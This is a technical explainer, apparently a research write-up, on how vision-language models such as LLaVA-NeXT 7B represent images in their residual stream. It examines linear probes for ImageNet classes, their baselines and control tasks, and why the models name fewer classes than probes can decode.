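# Linearly decodable image concepts in the residual stream of vision-language models

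## How an image enters a language model, and what a linear feature is

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers build many VLMs from language models trained only on text. They attach a second network that turns images into vectors, then fine-tune the combination on captions and questions about images. The resulting model can describe photographs that were not in its training data.

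It is harder to establish how the language model represents those photographs internally. A linear classifier, one of the simplest kinds, can often identify what an image shows from the model's hidden activations. Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Line of Sight* for many object classes in LLaVA-NeXT 7B, a popular open-source VLM. But a classifier's success doesn't show whether the model uses the information the classifier detects, or in what form the model holds it. Both questions depend on how an image enters the model.

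### From photograph to image tokens

LLaVA-NeXT 7B passes an image, such as a 672-by-672-pixel photograph of a hen, through three networks in turn. The model card from LLaVA (2024), the project that built the model, lists 303.5 million parameters for the image encoder, 21 million for the projector (which it calls the "connector"), and 6.74 billion for the language model, or backbone. The 7B model has two versions with different backbones. Rajaram and colleagues used the one built on Vicuna 7B, which its makers created by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared.

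The image encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. This version of CLIP accepts only pictures of 336 by 336 pixels, so LLaVA-NeXT cuts the photograph into four tiles of that size and adds a fifth picture, the whole photograph shrunk to 336 by 336. It uses other grids for photographs of other shapes. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) had already tried tiling on its predecessor, LLaVA-1.5, in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. In their tests, adding the shrunken photograph to the tiles raised a 7B model's score on MM-Vet, a benchmark of open-ended questions about images, from 31.9 to 35.1.

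CLIP divides each 336-pixel picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and its 24 layers turn each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers. *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) gives the resulting grid as 24 by 24, or 576 vectors. Five pictures therefore yield 2,880 vectors, the total that *From Inheritance to Saturation* (2026) reports for LLaVA-NeXT. The actual number varies somewhat because, in the tiling scheme of Liu and colleagues, the model discards vectors that cover only padding and adds a marker at the end of each row. The markers preserve the picture's shape when the grid becomes a single sequence.

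Next comes the projector. The first LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, introduced, used a single matrix to carry the image vectors into the space of word embeddings. LLaVA-1.5 replaced the matrix with a two-layer network, and LLaVA-NeXT reuses that design. For one patch vector $z$ it computes

$$h^{(0)} = W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1 z + b_1) + b_2,$$

where GELU is a smooth nonlinear function, $W_1$ takes 1,024 numbers to 4,096, and $W_2$ takes 4,096 to 4,096. The figure 4,096 is the width of Vicuna 7B, the length of the vector that stands for each word or word fragment in its input. It agrees with the model card: $1{,}024 \times 4{,}096 + 4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ comes to just under 21 million weights. The projector handles each patch separately, so any mixing between patches has to happen before it, in CLIP, or after it, in the language model.

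The projected vectors then take positions in the input sequence beside the words of the prompt. A position that holds such a vector is an image token. It has no vocabulary entry, and its vector of 4,096 numbers takes the place of a word's embedding. The hen image fills nearly three thousand positions, while a question like "What is shown in this image?" fills fewer than ten.

From here on Vicuna treats both kinds of token alike. *Not All Attention Heads Contribute to Critical Visual Token Selection* (2026) puts its depth at 32 layers, and each layer adds something to a running vector at every position. That running vector is the residual stream. Leaving out normalisation steps, layer $\ell$ at position $t$ does this:

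$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + a_t^{(\ell)} + m_t^{(\ell)}$$

The term $a$ is the output of attention, which brings in information from other positions. The term $m$ is the output of a small feed-forward network that works on position $t$ alone. Because layers add to the vector, the projector's original output remains in it unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by its output vocabulary matrix to get a score for every possible next token.

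Training had two stages. The first trained only the projector, on 558,000 image-text pairs. In the first LLaVA paper, Liu and colleagues described this stage as "training a compatible visual tokenizer for the frozen LLM". The second stage trained the full model on 760,000 examples and took about twenty hours on eight GPUs. This is very little compared with the training of the backbone, which is one reason to ask whether the fine-tuned model has acquired new visual representations or mostly reuses what Vicuna had already learned from text.

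The training loss for the first LLaVA counted only the words of the answer and the point where it stops, so the model was not trained to predict words at image positions. Visual training could therefore shape what Vicuna's layers compute at those positions only through the usefulness of those computations to later tokens.

### What an image token can and cannot read

Vicuna is a causal decoder, meaning that each position can draw information only from itself and from earlier positions. Pei, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference*, write the rule for a sequence of image tokens followed by text tokens as

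$$A = \mathrm{Softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)V, \qquad M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j \le i \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$ are linear functions of the residual stream, $d$ is the length of a key, and entry $(i,j)$ inside the softmax determines how much position $i$ takes from position $j$. An entry of $-\infty$ becomes a weight of zero. If the image comes first, every question token has a higher index than every image token, so question tokens can attend to image tokens but not the reverse. *Replay Before You Reply* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model also never revises the image tokens afterwards. At every layer, the activations at the image positions are the same whether the question is about the hen's colour or the weather.

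*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in another VLM, Qwen3-VL. It used cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) to compare image-token activations under different prompts with those for the image alone. The mean similarity was 0.91 when the question came after the image, and the paper attributes the difference from 1 to the system prompt, a fixed text that precedes the image. When the question came before the image, the mean fell to 0.86, and to 0.62 for the most affected patches. So a preceding question changes the image tokens, but on average it adds less change than the system prompt causes.

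Placing the image before the question is a convention of prompting. The first LLaVA's training data placed the image before or after the first question at random. However, most developers recommend putting the image first, and reversing the order can hurt performance. Abhinandan and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B answers "Yes" to everything on three benchmarks when the question comes first.

The mask keeps image tokens from attending to the text after them, which lowers accuracy, but usually only slightly. When Pei and colleagues lifted this restriction at inference time, accuracy on TextVQA, a benchmark about writing in images, rose from 32.0 to 38.5. Their other relaxations of the mask, on other tasks, added at most 1.5 points. Zhang and colleagues kept the mask but entered the image and question twice, so that the second copy of the image could attend to the first copy of the question.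 Average scores rose in all twelve models they tried, by between 0.1 and 1.7 points.

Much of the information flows in the opposite direction, from image to question. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) reports a test of 14 VLMs on prompts that each contained several questions about one image. Blocking only the earlier questions' attention to the image, while leaving their text in place, lowered accuracy on the later questions in every model, by 1.77 percentage points overall. The effect is modest, but the later questions could still attend to the image directly, so the drop must come from losing visual information that the earlier question tokens would otherwise have picked up and passed on.

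Abhinandan and colleagues blocked the position that produces the answer from attending directly to the image at all 36 layers of Qwen3-VL-8B. With the question placed last, accuracy on 250 yes/no items did not change. This suggests that the answer position gets its visual information indirectly, from the text tokens in between. But accuracy was only 0.588 before the block, not far above guessing, so the model may not have relied heavily on the image for these items.

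In an image-first prompt, a probing classifier trained on image tokens therefore uses a representation of the picture that the model computed without access to the question. Any processing of the picture that depends on the question must happen at text positions.

### Other ways to attach an image

LLaVA-NeXT is an adapter model, meaning that its developers attached an image encoder to an already trained language model through a small projector. Native models train on images and text together from the start. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) count Gemma 3 and GPT-4o as native models in *Too Late to Recall*. In a cross-attention model, such as Llama 3.2 Vision, the image takes up no positions in the text sequence. Extra attention blocks inside the backbone attend directly to the encoder's output, so there are no image tokens to probe in the sense used here.

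These categories are rough. Qwen2.5-VL has the architecture of an adapter model, but its multimodal training used more than four trillion tokens, and Venhoff and colleagues find that it behaves more like Gemma 3 than like the LLaVA models in several of their tests. Results from LLaVA-NeXT may reflect its brief training as much as its architecture.

### Concepts as directions

The residual stream at one position is a list of 4,096 numbers, and no single one of them needs to mean anything. The linear representation hypothesis is a proposal about how meaning is nevertheless laid out there. Rajaram and colleagues, citing Park, Choe and Veitch, give it as the idea that a concept corresponds to a one-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, in other words a direction. As a formula:

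$$h(x) \approx b + \sum_{c} \alpha_c(x)\, v_c$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation for input $x$, $b$ is a constant offset, $v_c$ is a fixed direction of length 1 for concept $c$, and the weight $\alpha_c(x)$ measures how strongly that concept is present. A photograph of a hen on dry leaves would have large weights for "hen" and "leaves" and a weight near zero for "pizza".

If the formula holds, reading a concept is easy. Subtract $b$ and take the dot product with the "hen" direction:

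$$v_{\text{hen}} \cdot (h - b) \approx \alpha_{\text{hen}} + \sum_{c \neq \text{hen}} \alpha_c\,(v_c \cdot v_{\text{hen}})$$

The second term is interference from other concepts, which stays small if the directions are nearly perpendicular and few concepts are active at once. A 4,096-dimensional space can contain at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions but far more nearly perpendicular ones, so a model could represent many more concepts than it has dimensions. If the hypothesis is right, adding a positive multiple of $v_{\text{hen}}$ to the activation should also make the model more likely to mention hens.

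Not everything in a language model fits. The best-known exception comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues, who found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Day number $k$ lies near

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right)u + \sin\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right)w$$

for two perpendicular directions $u$ and $w$. No single direction could do the same job, since a line that runs from Monday to Sunday puts those two neighbours at opposite ends. Rajaram and colleagues cite the case as information that models encode nonlinearly and ask how far image content escapes the same fate.

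A linear probe could still identify the day correctly every time, because seven points on a circle are the corners of a heptagon, and a straight line can separate any corner from the other six. Linear decodability is therefore a weaker property than the one the hypothesis describes. It shows that flat boundaries separate the classes, but not that each class has its own direction whose weight the model varies.

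To test any of this on images, researchers need a list of concepts with many labelled examples of each. Most use ImageNet-1K, which has well over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, with exactly one class per photograph. About 400 of the classes are animals, including more than a hundred breeds of dog, but there is no class for giraffes. Most of the others are manufactured objects such as vehicles, tools, furniture, clothing and musical instruments, and some are foods and landscapes. The only classes for people are bridegroom, baseball player and scuba diver.

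ImageNet-1K's omissions matter more than its odd selection of classes. It has no classes for colours, positions, numbers of things, actions or relations between objects, and the leaves under the hen go unlabelled. Rajaram and colleagues call ImageNet class a coarse kind of image information, which is fair for telling a hen from a pizza but less so for telling one terrier breed from another. Good accuracy on these classes is evidence about how a model represents the main object in a photograph, but not about how it represents the rest of the scene.

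The methods also support different conclusions. A linear probe that correctly predicts "hen" on new images shows that the concept can be read from the activations, whether or not the model uses it. Steering, which adds a direction to the activations during a run, can show that the direction affects the output. A sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few entries of a large dictionary, can reveal structure that nobody has labelled. The logit lens applies the output vocabulary matrix to an intermediate activation to show which words the activation lies closest to.

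## Training a probe to read ImageNet classes from image tokens

To train a linear probe, researchers freeze the model, record its activations on labelled examples, and fit a linear classifier to the recordings. For ImageNet classes, Rajaram and colleagues ran each photograph through LLaVA-NeXT and took the residual stream at one chosen layer $\ell$ of the backbone. They then averaged it over all $N$ image token positions:

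$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} h_t^{(\ell)}$$

This turns a photograph into a single list of 4,096 numbers. The probe is one linear layer that turns the list into a score for each class, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$s = W r + b, \qquad p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The matrix $W$ has one row of 4,096 weights per class, and $b$ has one offset per class.

As a toy example with two dimensions and three classes, suppose the pooled vector is $r = (2, 1)$, the offsets are zero, and the rows of $W$ are $(1, 0)$ for "hen", $(0, 1)$ for "dog" and $(-1, 1)$ for "pizza". The scores are 2, 1 and −1. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, which give probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 (the sum exceeds 1 because of rounding). The probe therefore predicts "hen".

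Training adjusts the rows to reduce the loss, which is usually $-\log p$ of the correct class. For a photograph of a hen, the loss in this example is 0.35. One step of plain gradient descent adds a multiple of $r$ to the "hen" row, in proportion to the 0.29 by which the predicted probability falls short of 1, and subtracts smaller multiples from the other two rows. With a step size of 1 and the offsets unchanged, this would raise the probability of "hen" from 0.71 to 0.97. Rajaram and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. They call the probe a "multiclass linear regression model" and don't name the loss, but softmax is the standard choice for a linear classifier with many classes, and Hewitt and Liang (2019) define their linear probe the same way in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

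The last step is to test the probe on photographs it wasn't trained on and count how often the correct class gets the highest score. ImageNet has 50,000 validation images for this, but Rajaram and colleagues don't describe their split.

Training does not determine the rows of $W$ uniquely, so the "hen" row is not necessarily the model's hen direction. Adding the same vector to every row changes all the scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The probabilities depend only on differences between rows, such as "hen" minus "dog", which describe the boundary between two classes.

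This recipe is now common. For example, *Responses Fall Short of Understanding* (2026) applies it to questions about documents, averaging the image tokens at each layer of the backbone and training a single linear layer on the result.

### The ImageNet result

Rajaram and colleagues trained probes on all of ImageNet-1K, where guessing would be right once in a thousand times, and compared them with five image models. The self-supervised models, DINO and DINOv2, learned from images without labels, SigLIP and CLIP from images paired with text, and ResNet-152 from labelled photographs. The probes performed strongly throughout the backbone, about as well as classifiers trained on self-supervised image features.

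Averaged activations inside LLaVA-NeXT's language model separate the thousand ImageNet classes about as well as features from networks built for vision. The model wasn't directly trained to do this, since its loss covered only the words in the answer.

The accuracies appear only in a chart. The text gives neither accuracies for individual classes nor the number of classes that a probe can decode, so it is unclear how many classes are in the abstract's "diverse set of ImageNet classes". An overall accuracy of 80 per cent could mean that every class reaches 80 per cent, or that 800 classes are decoded perfectly and 200 fail completely. Counting the decodable classes would also require an accuracy threshold, and beating chance would be a weak one, because a class recovered only 5 per cent of the time is already at fifty times chance.

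A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method in language research, distinguishes baselines, which show how well something simpler would do, from skylines, which show how well the best available system would do. The five image models are all closer to skylines. They show that LLaVA-NeXT's activations leave fairly little room for improvement, but not how much of the accuracy would remain if the backbone had done nothing useful.

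### What averaging over tokens discards

Because the probe is linear, it makes no difference whether it scores the average or averages the scores:

$$w \cdot r + b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(w \cdot h_t^{(\ell)} + b\right)$$

The pooled probe in effect averages each class's score over all the image tokens, so it can miss a small object. Suppose a hen covers 144 of a photograph's 2,880 image tokens, or 5 per cent. If each of those tokens scores 10 for "hen" and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.5, and a moderate score for "fence" across the whole background would exceed it. The probe is more likely to choose "hen" if attention, in CLIP or in the backbone, has already spread information about the hen to other positions.

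ImageNet photographs suit this method because they usually show one prominent object. Their backgrounds also help. A pooled probe can correctly predict "hen" partly from dry leaves or a farmyard, because hens tend to be found in those settings.

Averaging also removes the order of the tokens. The same vectors in a different arrangement have the same average, so a hen to the left of a dog could look the same as a hen to the right of it. Averaging can also lose which properties belong together. If each token adds a colour direction to a shape direction, a red cube beside a blue ball has the same average as a blue cube beside a red ball.

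Still, averaging does not lose all of this information, because each token's vector may itself carry information about position or the rest of the picture. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, averaged the projector's output in LLaVA-NeXT 7B and trained a linear probe on it to count between one and four objects in synthetic images. The probe was right 95.7 per cent of the time. A plain average of object vectors would not obviously allow this, so the individual vectors must contain some information about number.

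Photographs with several objects would be a problem even without averaging. ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, and the softmax makes the class probabilities sum to 1, so a higher probability for one class leaves less for the others. If a photograph labeled "hen" also contains a dog, the answer "dog" counts as an error, even though the activations may represent both animals well.

Researchers who want to study one object can use only the image tokens that contain it. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this and concatenates the tokens' vectors instead of averaging them. This preserves differences between patches but requires knowing where the object is, which ImageNet's class labels don't specify.

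### Preserving a concept or creating one

High accuracy at layer 20 doesn't show that the first 20 layers contributed anything, because CLIP had already processed the photograph.

Strictly speaking, the backbone cannot add any information about which object a photograph shows. Belinkov describes probing as a way to estimate mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Processing a signal can never increase what it reveals about its source. If $Y$ is the class, $Z$ the encoder's output, $H^{(0)}$ the complete set of projected image tokens and $H^{(\ell)}$ the same positions after layer $\ell$, then in an image-first prompt

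$$I(Y; H^{(\ell)}) \le I(Y; H^{(0)}) \le I(Y; Z).$$

(The system prompt also reaches the image tokens, but it is the same for every photograph and so reveals nothing about the class.)

The backbone can change the form of the information. Two classes might not be linearly separable in the projector's output, but later layers could make them so. In this sense, a backbone creates a linearly decodable concept if a linear probe is clearly more accurate on the backbone's activations than on its input. If the accuracy is about equal, the backbone has preserved the concept.

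Preservation takes no special effort in a residual stream, where the pooled vector at layer $\ell$ is just the pooled projector output plus the average of everything the layers have added:

$$r^{(\ell)} = r^{(0)} + \Delta^{(\ell)}$$

A probe that worked on $r^{(0)}$ will keep working on $r^{(\ell)}$ unless $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ disturbs the directions it reads. This can be tested by training a probe on the projector's output and applying it to later layers without retraining. If it still works, the later layers represent the class in much the same form as the projector's output. If it fails but a new probe trained on the later layer succeeds, the backbone has changed how the class is represented.

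ImageNet classes seem to become linearly separable mostly in the encoder. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of the encoder SigLIP 2 and reports that ImageNet accuracy rose from 12.8 per cent at layer 0 to 86.3 per cent at layer 26. Probes on the multimodal backbone that received the encoder's output did only slightly better than probes on that output, with minor gains from layer to layer. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) probed the averaged projector output, before any language-model layer. Across 13 models, these probes identified which of 20 categories an image belonged to in 74.4 to 78.5 per cent of cases, against 5 per cent by chance.

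Chandhok and colleagues made the comparison in LLaVA-NeXT 7B itself by training separate linear probes on the averaged outputs of the encoder, the projector and the language decoder. The first two datasets below cover broad object categories, and the other two cover dog breeds and bird species.

| Dataset | Encoder | Projector | Decoder output |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaintSkills | 99.8 | 99.8 | 94.2 |
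| Pascal VOC | 97.3 | 96.6 | 94.1 |
| Stanford Dogs | 90.4 | 87.2 | 37.5 |
| CUB birds | 90.0 | 85.0 | 22.5 |

In all four datasets, the encoder had already made the classes easy to separate, and the projector preserved nearly all of that separability. There is no sign that the backbone improved on its input. For breeds and species, accuracy at the decoder's output is far lower.

In *The LLM Bottleneck*, Tan, Qing and Gong (2025) found no such fall in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They trained probes on the average of the image tokens, using the same CUB birds and a much larger set of plants. Accuracy was about the same after the encoder, after the projector and after the last layer of the language model.

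The two results probably disagree because they come from different tokens as well as different models. Tan and colleagues averaged over image positions, while Chandhok and colleagues describe their last probe as reading the decoder's output tokens, which are closest to the model's answer. Fine distinctions between birds could survive at the image positions without reaching the positions where the model generates its answer.

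The ratio of two probe accuracies roughly measures how much information survives the language model. *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026) divides accuracy at the language model's final layer by accuracy at the output of the adapter (the equivalent of the projector) and adjusts for chance. Values above 100 per cent mean that the language model has amplified the signal. In speech models whose encoders were not aligned with text, the words became easier to decode and the speaker's identity became harder to decode. Without the adjustment for chance, the ratio calculated from Chandhok and colleagues' figures is 97 per cent for Pascal VOC and 43 per cent for Stanford Dogs.

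Whether the language model appears to improve on the encoder's representations can depend on which version of the encoder is the baseline, because some developers also fine-tune the encoder. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) studies LLaVA-OneVision 7B, whose multimodal training changed its SigLIP encoder. The original SigLIP outperformed the fine-tuned version on all six of the study's probing tasks. The language model improved on the representations from the fine-tuned encoder but still performed worse than the original SigLIP on three of the six tasks.

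One concept the backbone clearly does create is whether an object is the one the text refers to. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* placed the text before the image so that image tokens could attend to it, then used linear probes to distinguish the object the text referred to from the others. Probe accuracy was near chance (50 per cent) in early layers and peaked in middle to late layers. With control prompts that did not set the task, accuracy stayed at chance at every layer. The image encoder never receives the text, so the backbone must have added this information to the image tokens. ImageNet probes do not show this clear rise from near chance.

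Without an encoder, the backbone would also have to make object classes linearly decodable itself. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained models in which a single linear map takes patches of pixels directly into the backbone. If an object class is much easier to decode from such a model's later layers than from its raw patches, the backbone produced that decodable form. These models did worse on questions about images than models with an encoder, even when the backbone gained as many parameters as the encoder would have had. But adding vision-only modules to the earliest backbone layers brought performance to about the level of models with a separate encoder. Whether the encoder or the backbone makes objects decodable therefore depends partly on the model's design, and findings from LLaVA-NeXT may not apply to models without an encoder.

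Brown and colleagues also found that longer encoder pretraining raised ImageNet accuracy but not average scores on visual question answering, which is a reason not to treat ImageNet accuracy as a general measure of visual understanding.

### Baselines and control tasks

A probe for 1,000 classes on 4,096 dimensions has about 4.1 million parameters, so it may have learned the task itself instead of just reading an answer the model had worked out. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure this. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. The model can't have represented these labels, so a probe can only succeed by memorising the label for each word. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on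 the real task minus accuracy on the control.

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real labels and 71.2 on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe was no more informative about ELMo, but it was much better at memorising. This is a good argument for linear probes, though the 71.2 per cent on random labels shows that they memorise a fair amount too.

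In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object that a control task gives a word like "love" the same label every time, although in English it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. They think this makes the control too easy and too unlike language for a fair comparison.

Transferring the idea to images is awkward for a different reason. A probe can meet the word "dog" in both training and testing, but photographs generally don't recur. Chandhok and colleagues ran a control with randomly shuffled labels. If every photograph gets its own random label, though, even a probe that memorises its training set perfectly can only guess on new photographs. Chance performance on that control rules out some errors, such as test images leaking into the training set, but it hardly measures the probe's capacity. Belinkov similarly finds it less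 clear how to build a control task for sentences than for words.

A closer equivalent would assign random labels to whole classes. One could sort the 1,000 ImageNet classes into ten natural groups, such as dogs, birds and vehicles, and then into ten random groups. A probe could learn either grouping by recognising each class and memorising its group. If it did much better on the natural groups, that would be evidence that the model represents "dog" or "vehicle" in addition to the individual classes.

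For the original 1,000 classes, memorisation is probably a less serious concern than whether the regularities a probe finds come from the backbone. A flat boundary in 4,096 dimensions can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 points in general position, but ImageNet's training set is hundreds of times larger, so a probe trained on most of it has to find regularities that hold across many images.

Researchers could better judge how much Vicuna's trained layers contribute by replacing them with random ones, keeping CLIP and the projector as they are, and training the probe again. Hewitt and Liang's results suggest that such a baseline can be surprisingly strong. They put an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, and a linear probe on its output still reached 96.3 per cent accuracy, against 97.2 and 96.6 for ELMo's two trained layers. In LLaVA-NeXT, the residual stream would also carry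 the projector's output through the random layers, so a good deal of class information would probably remain.

*A failure of Imagination* (2026) uses a randomly initialised decoder as a control for probes that count shapes, but their input is the code that draws the shapes, which is text. It also finds that decoders trained on images are not significantly better at this task than their language-only counterparts. To make the same comparison at image positions, one could send LLaVA-NeXT's projected image vectors through the original Vicuna. This would show how much visual fine-tuning has changed the vectors' linear structure.

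The last check is to test the probe on images from another source. Photographs in ImageNet's training and validation sets come from the same collection and have similar framing and backgrounds. A probe that relies on farmyards to find hens will do well on both sets but poorly on drawings of hens or on hens in kitchens. Chandhok and colleagues' comparison uses several datasets but trains a separate probe for each, so it doesn't test whether the same probe works on images from different sources.

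Rajaram and colleagues report none of these checks. Their comparison with CLIP comes closest, since LLaVA-NeXT's encoder is a CLIP model, but they don't specify which version they compared or whether its probe read the same averaged patch vectors that enter the projector. Chandhok and colleagues report encoder and projector probes for the same 7B model, along with a shuffled-label control, but on other datasets. The random-weights baseline and the test on images from another source would both take little work to run with the existing recipe.

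Even a probe that passed every check would not show that the model uses the concept. This is Belinkov's main objection to probing, and he attributes the problem to training the model and the probe separately. He cites experiments by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes could predict a property of sentences that was useless for the task the model had learned. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a language model's activations and found that the model did not necessarily need the easily decoded properties to predict words. Rajaram and colleagues accept the objection and cite Belinkov's review as their reason for then steering the model.

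## Classes a probe can read and classes the model can name

Before steering a model, one can ask it what a photograph shows and compare its answers with a probe's. Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) did this in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, a study of ten models. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the predecessor of LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the probe recognised many classes that the model failed to name.

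### The gap in LLaVA-1.5

They showed the model each photograph with the question "What type of object is in this photo?" and recorded the last layer's activations. They trained one linear probe on the average activation over all input tokens, including the question's, and another on the activation at the last token, a colon after which the model begins its answer. For comparison, they trained a linear classifier on the output of the model's CLIP encoder. The table gives the percentage correct.

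| Dataset | Classifier on CLIP encoder | Probe on averaged tokens | Open-ended naming |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 85.2 | 77.1 | 22.8 |
| Flowers102 | 98.6 | 96.2 | 5.9 |
| StanfordCars | 91.5 | 82.8 | 0.0 |
| Caltech101 | 97.6 | 97.3 | 47.1 |

The probe scores are slightly inflated because Zhang and colleagues report the best result on the validation images instead of fixing the probe beforehand. This can't explain the 54-point gap on ImageNet.

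The last-token probe did almost as well, with 76.9 per cent on ImageNet and 94.5 on Flowers102. This result is more surprising, because the model generates the first word of its answer from the activation at that same position. On ImageNet, the model's own vocabulary matrix and its generated answers each give the right name less than a quarter of the time.

The Flowers102 result also conflicts with what Chandhok and colleagues found at the decoder's output. Their probe on LLaVA-1.5-7B reached only 25.9 per cent on dog breeds and 34.1 per cent on bird species, hardly better than the model's answers. The datasets, probed tokens and prompts differ; Chandhok and colleagues listed the possible answers in the question. Whatever the reason for the conflict, the Flowers102 result shows that fine distinctions can reach the position where the answer begins.

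### How much the scoring explains

Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it contained the exact class name, so "a dog" scored zero for a Norwich terrier even though it is accurate. StanfordCars classes specify make, model and year, which few people would give when asked what type of object they see, so the 0.0 in the table is weak evidence of what the model can recognise.

Accepting ImageNet's listed synonyms raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score only from 22.8 to 24.6 per cent. But correct answers that are too broad still count as wrong.

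A better test gives the model no chance to be vague. For each class name, Zhang and colleagues computed the probability that the model would generate it, and took the highest-scoring name as the answer. This raised ImageNet accuracy to 35.3 per cent. They then corrected for names that the model finds likely whatever the picture, using classifier-free guidance:

$$\text{score}(c) = t\,P(c \mid \text{image}, \text{prompt}) + (1-t)\,P(c \mid \text{prompt})$$

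When $t$ is above 1, the second term subtracts some of the probability the name has without the image. Suppose "dog" has probability 0.30 with the image and 0.25 without it, while "hen" has 0.25 with the image and 0.05 without it. With $t = 2$, "dog" scores 0.35 and "hen" scores 0.45. "Hen" wins because the image raised its probability more.

Guidance, which scores the class names, raised accuracy to 47.6 per cent on ImageNet and 48.8 per cent on StanfordCars, on samples of 1,000 photographs. So the model had a good deal of information about car models that did not appear in its free answers. On ImageNet, guidance closed a little under half of the accuracy gap between free answers and the probe, without further training.

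The rest of the gap is real. CLIP picks the correct ImageNet name 74.8 per cent of the time without training on the dataset's labels, by comparing the photograph with a short text for each class. LLaVA keeps CLIP's image encoder but not its text encoder, so it has to relearn which words go with which pictures.

### The causes Zhang and colleagues tested

Rewording the question changed ImageNet accuracy by about three points at most. Asking the model to think step by step helped somewhat when the question listed the classes, raising accuracy on Flowers102 from 10.2 to 18.1 per cent.

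Long lists of classes might also confuse a language model, so the models were also tested with shorter ones. With 100 options chosen at random from ImageNet, LLaVA-1.5-7B was right 46.6 per cent of the time and CLIP 92.7 per cent. With only two options, the scores were 94.3 and 99.8 per cent. Two random ImageNet classes are usually easy to tell apart. On StanfordCars, where both options are cars, LLaVA scored only 78.5 per cent, while CLIP scored 99.8.

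The probes suggested that the language model retained most of the class information, leaving the training objective and the training data as possible reasons it struggled to name classes. To test the objective, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned only LLaVA's projector on ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, still training the model to generate the class name as text. Accuracy rose to 85.7 per cent, about the same as the linear classifier on CLIP.

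Vicuna's weights stayed fixed throughout, so its layers could already produce the names once the projector supplied image tokens in a suitable form. Training the language model as well was unstable on ImageNet and brought no clear benefit on the other three datasets. Captions that mentioned the class also worked as training text. A model trained on them included the correct name in its captions for 92.0 per cent of the Flowers102 images, compared with 97.6 per cent for a model trained on bare labels.

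### Class frequency in the training data

Because LLaVA-1.5's training data is public, Zhang and colleagues could count how often each ImageNet class name appears in it. The model was right 82.7 per cent of the time for classes whose names occurred more than 10,000 times, but only 3.0 per cent of the time for those whose names occurred fewer than ten times. The rank correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.76, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly. CLIP's accuracy on the same classes was almost unrelated to these counts (−0.13), as was LLaVA's after fine-tuning on ImageNet (−0.02).

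The exact-name rule probably inflates this correlation. Frequent names tend to be ordinary words that people use unprompted, such as "pizza", while rare names tend to be those of breeds and species, which people more naturally call by a broader word. The fine-tuning experiment is stronger evidence that data matters, because accuracy rose when the researchers changed the data.

Chandhok and colleagues avoided the exact-name problem by giving the model a list of answers to choose from, where a random guess would be right 6.6 per cent of the time. On broad categories, LLaVA-NeXT 7B was nearly as accurate as probes on its projector, scoring 97.7 per cent on PaintSkills and 94.1 per cent on Pascal VOC. Its accuracy fell to 31.0 per cent on dog breeds and 18.0 per cent on birds, where the projector probes had stayed above 80 per cent. A version with a 34-billion-parameter backbone reached 49.4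 per cent on dog breeds, still far below its projector probe. Only 0.17 per cent of the instruction data for LLaVA-1.5 concerned dog breeds.

Results on fish species fit the same pattern. In *FishNet++* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL was the best open-source model on frequent species, but the encoder SigLIP did better on rare ones. The task was difficult for all the models.

Teaching a model names can also improve its answers to other questions. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 generate multiple-choice questions from the Wikipedia pages of ImageNet classes and kept 2,000 after filtering. Each requires identifying an object to answer something else about it, such as where the animal in the photograph comes from. Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on ImageNet together with its original instruction data raised its score on these questions by 11.8 points, to 49.8 per cent. Training on ImageNet alone lowered the score to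 30.6 per cent, so learning the labels was not enough if the model lost its ability to answer questions.

### Failures that don't depend on class names

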